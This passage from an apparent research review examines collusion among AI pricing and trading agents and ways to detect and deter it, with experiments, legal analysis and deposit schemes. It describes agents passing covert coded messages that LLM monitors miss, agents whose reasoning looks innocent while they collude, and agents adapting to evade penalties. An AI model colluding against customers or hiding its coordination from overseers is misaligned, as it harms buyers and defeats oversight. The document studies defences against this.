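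They then switched off learning and calculated the best way to exploit each algorithm's rival, which would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. The one-period price cut that Calvano and colleagues tested lost money in 92% of the pairs. A better sequence of prices would have been profitable, but the algorithms never found it. This kind of collusion depends more on habit than on policing. It also depends on the partner, since prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13% when the researchers matched algorithms from separate training runs.

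In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They copied a running market, including its future random draws, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10%. Any difference between the rival's next price in the copy and in the original was a response to the cut. A rival that matches the cut in full scores 1, while one that only maximizes its current profit scores roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

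Researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of scripted rival. One copied the model's last price, and the other often undercut it. When each trained agent was paired with a copy of itself, both types charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. Agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% price cut, so the cut was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut in full, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs. An auditor who had only the prices would have seen the same apparent collusion in both types, although only the second had any defence against undercutting.

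Tran and Yu tested nine models that had only a prompt in the pricing game. Only GPT-5.2 punished rivals, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions.

Tran and Yu find that Calvano's algorithms punish price cuts, which seems to contradict Lopes de Moraes and De Losso. The results differ mostly because the two teams tested different things. Both found that a one-period cut usually loses money, but only Lopes de Moraes and De Losso looked for the most profitable way to cheat over many periods.

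### Seeing a partner's transactions

Tran and Yu also varied what agents could see of each other, which makes their study the most relevant to a public ledger. In their second market, two traders privately learned the value of an asset and then placed orders for it. They would earn the most if both traded cautiously, but each could gain by trading more. Normally a trader saw only the total of all orders, including random ones from uninformed traders, but in some versions it could see exactly what its rival had ordered.

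Seeing each other's orders did not lead the traders to punish each other. In 24 tests, no trader responded significantly when the researchers forced the other to trade more aggressively. This doesn't show that visibility is useless to colluders, because the traders were earning no more than competitive profits and so had no cartel to protect.

As a check, the researchers also told Qwen3-8B traders to collude. In the prompt, they set a limit on orders and told each trader to punish the other for exceeding it.

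| What the traders could see | Response to a cheating partner | Did cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's orders | 0.34 (± 0.16) | No significant gain |
| Only the total of all orders | 0.06 (± 0.08) | Yes |

The response is how much a trader changed its order per unit of the asset's value, so zero means no punishment. Traders who saw only the total couldn't tell cheating from the random orders, and they often punished when nobody had cheated. Together they ordered 0.97 per unit of value, although they had agreed on 0.70.

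This is what the theory of secret price cuts predicts, and it is the best experimental evidence that a record of individual transactions helps AI colluders police one another. However, the experiment was a check on the researchers' method, and it used one small model that was instructed to collude and punish. It supports the claim that colluding agents could use a ledger this way, but the 24 tests without such instructions showed no sign that agents would choose to.

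### Reading the agents' reasoning

An overseer might look for collusion in the reasoning that models write before they act. Lee and Park tested this approach with nine language models in markets of two and three sellers. They compared each model's account of what influenced its prices with what actually seemed to influence them. They judged the actual influences largely by whether past changes in one quantity helped to predict another.

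Models that explained their pricing accurately did not necessarily charge competitive prices. In the markets with three sellers, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which rivals it was responding to but still charged more than the competitive price. An overseer who checked only whether its reasoning was truthful would have approved it. The most collusive model was open about its cooperative aims but gave a poor account of what drove its prices.

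Truthful reasoning can also look innocent. Seller A might write, "B charges one cent, so I will too." That describes tacit collusion, but a law-abiding seller could write the same sentence.

The position paper on certification found that researchers could steer DeepSeek-R1 agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition without another language model detecting the difference in the agents' reasoning. Tran and Yu found that open-weight agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never carried them out. An overseer who relied on these statements would have made the opposite error and wrongly accused the agents of enforcing a cartel.

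In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rank the evidence about trading agents, with outside records, including those on blockchains, first and an agent's own explanation last. This ranking makes sense for establishing what an agent paid, but it is less helpful for establishing why, since the ledger doesn't record reasons.

### Changing a message to see who reacts

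*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) looks for collusion in how an agent responds to a message instead of in the message itself. The experiment used a smaller version of Agrawal's auction, with three sellers and three buyers. Two sellers had a secret code, in which a message starting with S meant "hold your price" and one starting with L meant "lower it". To anyone else, the messages looked like ordinary remarks about the market.

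The test has four steps:

1. Take a message that the partner received, and reword it so that the meaning stays the same but the code is lost.
2. Rerun the partner's model with each version, and measure how much its choice of price changes.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model in the partner's position but without its private instructions and memory.
4. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

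A gap of 0 means the wording affected the partner and the outsider equally, and a gap of 1 means it completely changed the partner's behaviour but had no effect on the outsider's. The gap was 0.59 when the sellers used the code alone, and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the three conditions without a code.

A monitor that read only the sender's messages found no collusion in any of the 50 markets. Another, which read every seller's messages, flagged 9 of the 10 markets where nobody was colluding. The models and prompts differed from Agrawal's, but these results are a reason for caution about any overseer that relies on a language model to judge messages.

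The test worked well under favourable conditions. It requires the agents' logged prompts and the ability to rerun their models, and an outsider with only a ledger has neither. It also assumes that the colluders don't expect it. Denamganaï included sellers who shared a joint reward but sent neutral messages, and the test missed them, as expected, because their messages contained no code. It would miss tacit collusion for the same reason.

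An authority that could rerun agents might adapt the test to payments. If it suspected that A was signalling to B through the last digits of its transfers, as bidders in the spectrum auctions did through the last digits of their bids, it could change those digits in B's input and see whether B reacted more than an outsider would. Nobody seems to have tried this.

### An experiment with a ledger

Researchers could separate the effects of the ledger, observation and fines by running the same market with two types of record and three levels of oversight, for six combinations in all. Sellers would either see only their own sales or also read a ledger of everyone's. With each type of record, some sellers would hear nothing about oversight, some would learn that an authority reads their payments, and some would also face fines. For sellers who hear nothing about oversight, the ledger would have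 to be readable only by sellers, or they might assume that an authority was reading it too.

The market should also be one where customers stay away on many days, because theory predicts that a ledger makes no difference to two sellers who have customers every day. The researchers would need to force occasional price cuts, as Tran and Yu did, to learn whether the sellers were using the ledger to punish each other.

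*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports prices 36% above the competitive benchmark with three patient sellers, but only 3% above it with five. Cong and He expect a ledger to help colluders most when there are many of them. An experiment to test whether a ledger helps colluders would therefore need more than two sellers, and using five or more would make the test more demanding.

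## From a visible transfer to a penalty

The threat of a fine deters seller A only if there is a real chance that A's operator will have to pay it. Someone has to read the ledger, recognise A's payment to seller B as collusion, find out who controls A's address, and impose a loss on that person or firm. A public ledger makes the first step easy but helps much less with the others.

### When collusion stops paying

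Let G be the operator's gain from colluding, d the chance that an auditor detects the collusion, a the chance that the auditor can then attribute it to the operator, and L the loss that follows. On average, collusion doesn't pay if:

d × a × L > G

Suppose G is $1,000, which A earns in 25 days at $40 a day. If d is 0.9 and a is 0.15, the operator faces a 13.5% chance of punishment, so the penalty must exceed about $7,400. Both probabilities are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured them for agent payments.

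| Chance of detection | Chance of attribution | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | $7,407 |
| 1 | 0.15 | $6,667 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | $3,704 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | $1,235 |
| 0.18 | 0.15 | $37,037 |

Attribution matters most in this example because it has the most room to improve. Perfect detection would lower the required penalty by only a tenth, while doubling the chance of attribution would halve it.

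A detection rate of 0.9 is also optimistic, because side payments can look like ordinary purchases. If auditors see 90% of the side payments but recognise only a fifth of those as collusive, d falls to 0.18, as in the last row.

Identifying the operator behind tiny payments is hard to justify, and operators can easily avoid it by using disposable addresses. Tracing an address to a person can take subpoenas and weeks of work, which few authorities would spend on a $1,000 case. If authorities punish only the address, the operator loses at most what is in it, perhaps $50. A higher fine doesn't solve this, because an operator nobody can find pays nothing, and a shell company can pay only what it owns.

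### Agreements, parallel prices and pricing algorithms

American cartel law requires proof of an agreement. Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide markets or restrict output, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. Tacit collusion involves no agreement, so it is normally legal.

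Courts look for evidence of collusion beyond parallel prices, and a side payment is a strong form of it. Two sellers, A and B, might both charge one cent without colluding, but A is unlikely to pay B $40 a day unless B has promised something in return. The accuser must still prove that A and B control the ledger addresses, that they compete, and that B supplied nothing worth $40.

The best evidence that B ran no searches is in B's server logs. A customer who sues can usually demand those logs only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so a customer who has only the ledger must get past that motion without them. The California Legislature's *AB 325*, in force since 1 January 2026, made this easier in California. A complaint under the Cartwright Act now needs only facts that make an agreement plausible, and it need not rule out independent action.

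Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* contrasts California's standard with a stricter federal one, under which the plaintiff's facts must tend to exclude the possibility of independent action. This probably overstates the difference. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required only that a complaint plausibly allege an agreement, although it held that parallel conduct alone was not enough. The stricter test comes from a 1986 decision about a later stage of litigation.

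AB 325 also added California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, which bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an illegal agreement or while coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. An algorithm is common if two or more persons use it and it draws on competitor data to influence prices or other terms.

The definition doesn't exclude public data, so a tool that reads sales from Base and recommends prices to both A and B would probably qualify, while a pricing agent that only A uses would not. It is less clear whether two separate agents that run on the same language model count as one algorithm.

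This section allows even a shared tool if there is no agreement or coercion, so it does not cover tacit collusion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, describes the bill as clarifying that price-fixers who use such algorithms violate the Cartwright Act. A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal penalty for corporations to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

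Federal prosecutors are relying on the existing Sherman Act. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The department is still pursuing its case over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026.

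European Union law covers a little more conduct. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union applies to agreements and also to "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a full agreement. But in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices don't prove such a practice unless coordination is the only plausible explanation. A side payment would help rule out innocent explanations there too.

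The same court's *Eturas* judgment (2016) is closer to agent markets. The administrator of a shared booking system had sent travel agencies a message about capping their online discounts at 3%. The court allowed judges to presume that agencies that knew of the message had colluded, unless they had distanced themselves from it. A marketplace that proposed a minimum price to sellers' agents could create a similar case, and judges would have to decide whether an operator knows what its agent has read.

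An AI agent is not a legal person in either jurisdiction, so only people or firms can be fined. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's direction and rejects the excuse that software set the price. American companies are also liable for what their employees and representatives do at work. It is unsettled whether two AI agents can form an illegal agreement that neither operator wanted or knew about. France's Autorité de la concurrence studied the sector in its *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), but an opinion doesn't create new offences.

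In Europe, the fine may also be too small to deter collusion, because the Commission can fine a firm at most 10% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year. If A sells only searches and splits the market with B, its turnover is about $18,250 a year, so its fine can't exceed about $1,825. Its gain from a year of collusion is $14,600. A would still profit even if it were certain to be fined, unless customers also won damages or A belonged to a larger group.

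American customers can claim three times their losses. A year of overcharges by A and B comes to $29,200, or $87,600 when tripled. That is still very little for an antitrust suit, although customers who win also recover their legal fees.

### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Marketplaces can punish agents without going to court. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists penalties such as lower trust scores, loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion. Automatic penalties can work. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that fines reduced severe collusion far more than a written ban did. But exclusion is a weak penalty if the operator can return with a new address.

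A deposit is harder to escape because the operator has already paid it. The marketplace can keep it without knowing who the operator is, so the condition no longer depends on attribution. In the $1,000 example, a deposit of just over $1,111 would be enough, compared with a penalty of about $7,400.

The marketplace still has to detect the collusion, and colluders are the best informants. Idowu and colleagues give the example of the truck maker MAN, which revealed a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion under a leniency programme.

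Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, designed a similar scheme for robots that share work. Every agent registers its identity and places an "honesty deposit" in a smart contract. An agent that reports its fellow colluders receives their deposits. Reporting takes five steps:

1. The reporter tells the system's manager how many agents are colluding and gives a new, anonymous address for payment. It encrypts the message and adds a ring signature, which proves that someone in a group signed without revealing who.
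2. The manager creates a smart contract for the case and puts the reward in it. The reporter adds a deposit of its own.
3. The reporter sends encrypted evidence that names the colluders and describes their plan.
4. The manager watches the accused agents to see whether they carry it out.
5. If they do, the contract pays the reporter, and the manager confiscates the colluders' honesty deposits. If they don't, the reporter loses its reporting deposit.

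Liu and colleagues support the scheme with four theorems. Theorem 1 sets the honesty deposit, D. Suppose n colluders take all M available tasks and make a profit of u on each. A silent colluder earns Mu/n, while a reporter earns the other n − 1 deposits, so reporting earns at least as much as silence if D ≥ Mu/(n(n − 1)). The required deposit is largest with two colluders, at Mu/2. A and B would share $29,200 from a year of collusion, so each would have to deposit at least $14,600. The formula leaves out what colluders save by skipping any paid work, and counting those savings would raise the required deposit.

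Theorem 2 concerns retaliation. Colluders could demand deposits from one another and confiscate the reporter's, so the scheme depends on keeping the reporter anonymous. Liu and colleagues calculate that with N registered agents, anyone trying to identify the reporter has only a 1 in N chance. But colluders can narrow the suspects to the few who knew of the plan. If only A and B knew, B can tell that A reported it. Anonymity is therefore weakest in the two-colluder case, which is the case that sets the deposit.

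Theorem 3 is meant to rule out false reports. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit makes them unprofitable, but the reward grows in proportion to the deposit, so raising the deposit does not change whether a false report is profitable. By their formula, a false report that names n agents, including the reporter, loses money only if the manager accepts such reports less than 1/n of the time. With five agents, that means less than 20% of the time. In Theorem 4, they add that the contract will transfer the money correctly if the contract and the blockchain are secure.

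In the simulations, ten agents run by language models shared 1,000 tasks worth 100 units each. Without an honesty deposit, they always colluded. At the models' least random setting, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. At the most random setting, bringing collusion close to zero in all the models required a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000. Anonymity also reduced collusion. Without it, DeepSeek's collusion rate at a deposit of 1,000 rose from 63% to 85%.

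These deposits are far smaller than Theorem 1 requires. Its formula gives 50,000 before costs, about seven times what an honest agent earned in a whole run. The theorem therefore can't explain why the models stopped colluding when the deposit was 1,000 or 2,000. The models may have responded more to the description of the rules than to the sums at stake.

The scheme's most important assumption is that an honest manager can recognise collusion by watching the accused. Step 4 is therefore still a form of detection, with a report to show the manager where to look, although Liu and colleagues present their approach as an alternative to detection. In simulations with one true report and two false ones, the manager accepted only the true one, so the tests give little evidence of how often a real manager would be wrong.

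A public ledger could confirm some tips. If A reports that it will send B 4,000 one-cent payments tonight for staying out of the market, the manager can watch them arrive. But A could also use such payments to frame B. Nobody needs B's permission to send it USDC, so A could invent a cartel, send B the $40 and collect B's deposit. The manager would also have to check whether B had stayed out of the market.

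Reporting old side payments on the ledger would earn no reward, because the scheme pays nothing for reports made after the harm has begun. The scheme would also miss tacit collusion, since sellers who collude tacitly have no plan to reveal.

Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. Liu's scheme resists this because the reward comes from the colluders' own deposits, so the group as a whole gains nothing. A bounty paid from outside funds would be easier to exploit.

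Another proposal, which Idowu and colleagues attribute to Banerjee (2023), doesn't require a confession. A platform promises to top up the income of the first seller to cut its price, but only if rivals then cut theirs to punish it. If A charged 0.9 cents and B responded by dropping its price to cost, the platform would compensate A. B's threat would no longer deter A, and in theory the platform would never have to pay. Paid prices on a public ledger could show both cuts, but the platform would have to distinguish B's punishment from ordinary competition.

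### Deposits for agents that can start again

Reputation might reduce the deposit an agent needs, because an agent caught cheating loses future business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents that can abandon a bad reputation and return under a new identity. In the model, a better reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

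For an agent that considers only the current period, the required deposit as a share of its business is approximately:

(s − f − r) / (1 − c)

Here s is the share of the business that the agent can steal, f is its honest fee, r is the cost of starting again as a share of its business, and c is the cost per period of locking up one dollar. The formula leaves out what the agent spends on quality.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of business per period, c is 3 cents, and the discount factor is 0.9. In the paper's baseline, the agent can either earn a $60 fee or steal $700 and pay $50 to start again. Without a deposit, working honestly forever is worth $600.

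If a new identity attracts only $10 of business per period and that amount hardly grows, stealing once and then working honestly is worth about $655. The agent would steal, but a deposit of about $79 would stop it. If it could instead rebuild its reputation immediately, it would lose no future business by stealing, and the formula gives a deposit of about $608.

Xiong and colleagues found that fake reviews cost very little, so agents on x402 are probably closer to the $608 case. Nearly all of the penalty then has to come from the deposit.

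Collusion would require a larger deposit than theft. Gatta and colleagues assume that a cheating agent always forfeits its deposit. This is reasonable when customers notice missing money, but they may never notice a cartel. If the chance of forfeiture were only 50%, the required deposit would rise from $608 to about $1,255, more than the agent's entire business for the period.

Large deposits also burden honest agents. In the model, an agent with more money locked up spends less on quality. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can even increase the temptation to cheat at some levels of reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, held in an asset that has few other uses or pays a return. USDC that earns nothing while locked up would be a poor choice, because its owner could otherwise lend it out.

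### Permanent ledgers and fixed identities

A marketplace could instead refuse to admit anonymous agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Distributional AGI Safety* as part of a plan for controlling large networks of AI agents. They think such networks could reach general intelligence before any single system does.

Each agent, including any created by another agent, would have a permanent cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. A ledger that nobody can alter would record transactions and the main reasons for agents' decisions, so that overseers could trace harm to its source. Overseers would search the payments for loops and signs of price-fixing, and could freeze deposits and revoke identities.

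If this made attribution certain, the penalty in the $1,000 example would only have to exceed $1,111, even without a deposit. Attribution depends mostly on the link to a legal owner. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes identifiers that agents can carry between platforms, but an operator could create thousands of them. The paper therefore also suggests requiring proof, for some activities, that a real person is behind an agent. *TessIndex* (2026) argues that current identity systems can't trace authority from a person through an agent to the tools it uses.

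One of the objections Idowu and colleagues raise to systems of this kind is that investigators may be unable to tell which part of a model or its training produced the collusion, so a penalty could fall on a firm that never programmed the collusion. This uncertainty is a serious obstacle to repairing the model but a lesser one to fining its operator, because a marketplace could make owners responsible for their agents' conduct, whatever caused it, as a condition of entry.

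Another objection is that a developer can change a model by 1%, give it a new name and escape its record. Tomašev and colleagues largely avoid this by attaching identity to the owner. But an owner can set up a new company or register agents in someone else's name, so the directory would need to check who ultimately controls each firm. Even then, the owners of A and B could make side payments by bank transfer, outside the marketplace's ledger.

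The harder problem is telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Suppose auditors punish 90% of colluders but also 10% of honest sellers. Staying honest then lowers a seller's risk of punishment by only 80 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed $1,250 to deter a $1,000 gain. With a penalty that large, honest sellers would lose $125 each on average. Some might stop buying from competitors, even when the purchase would benefit customers.

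Idowu and colleagues expect colluding agents to adapt by adding noise or changing their patterns once they learn what triggers a penalty. Tomašev and colleagues would keep details of the monitoring system from the agents and restrict incident reports to vetted overseers. Restricting the transaction ledger in the same way would let overseers trace A's payments without letting B watch A's sales.
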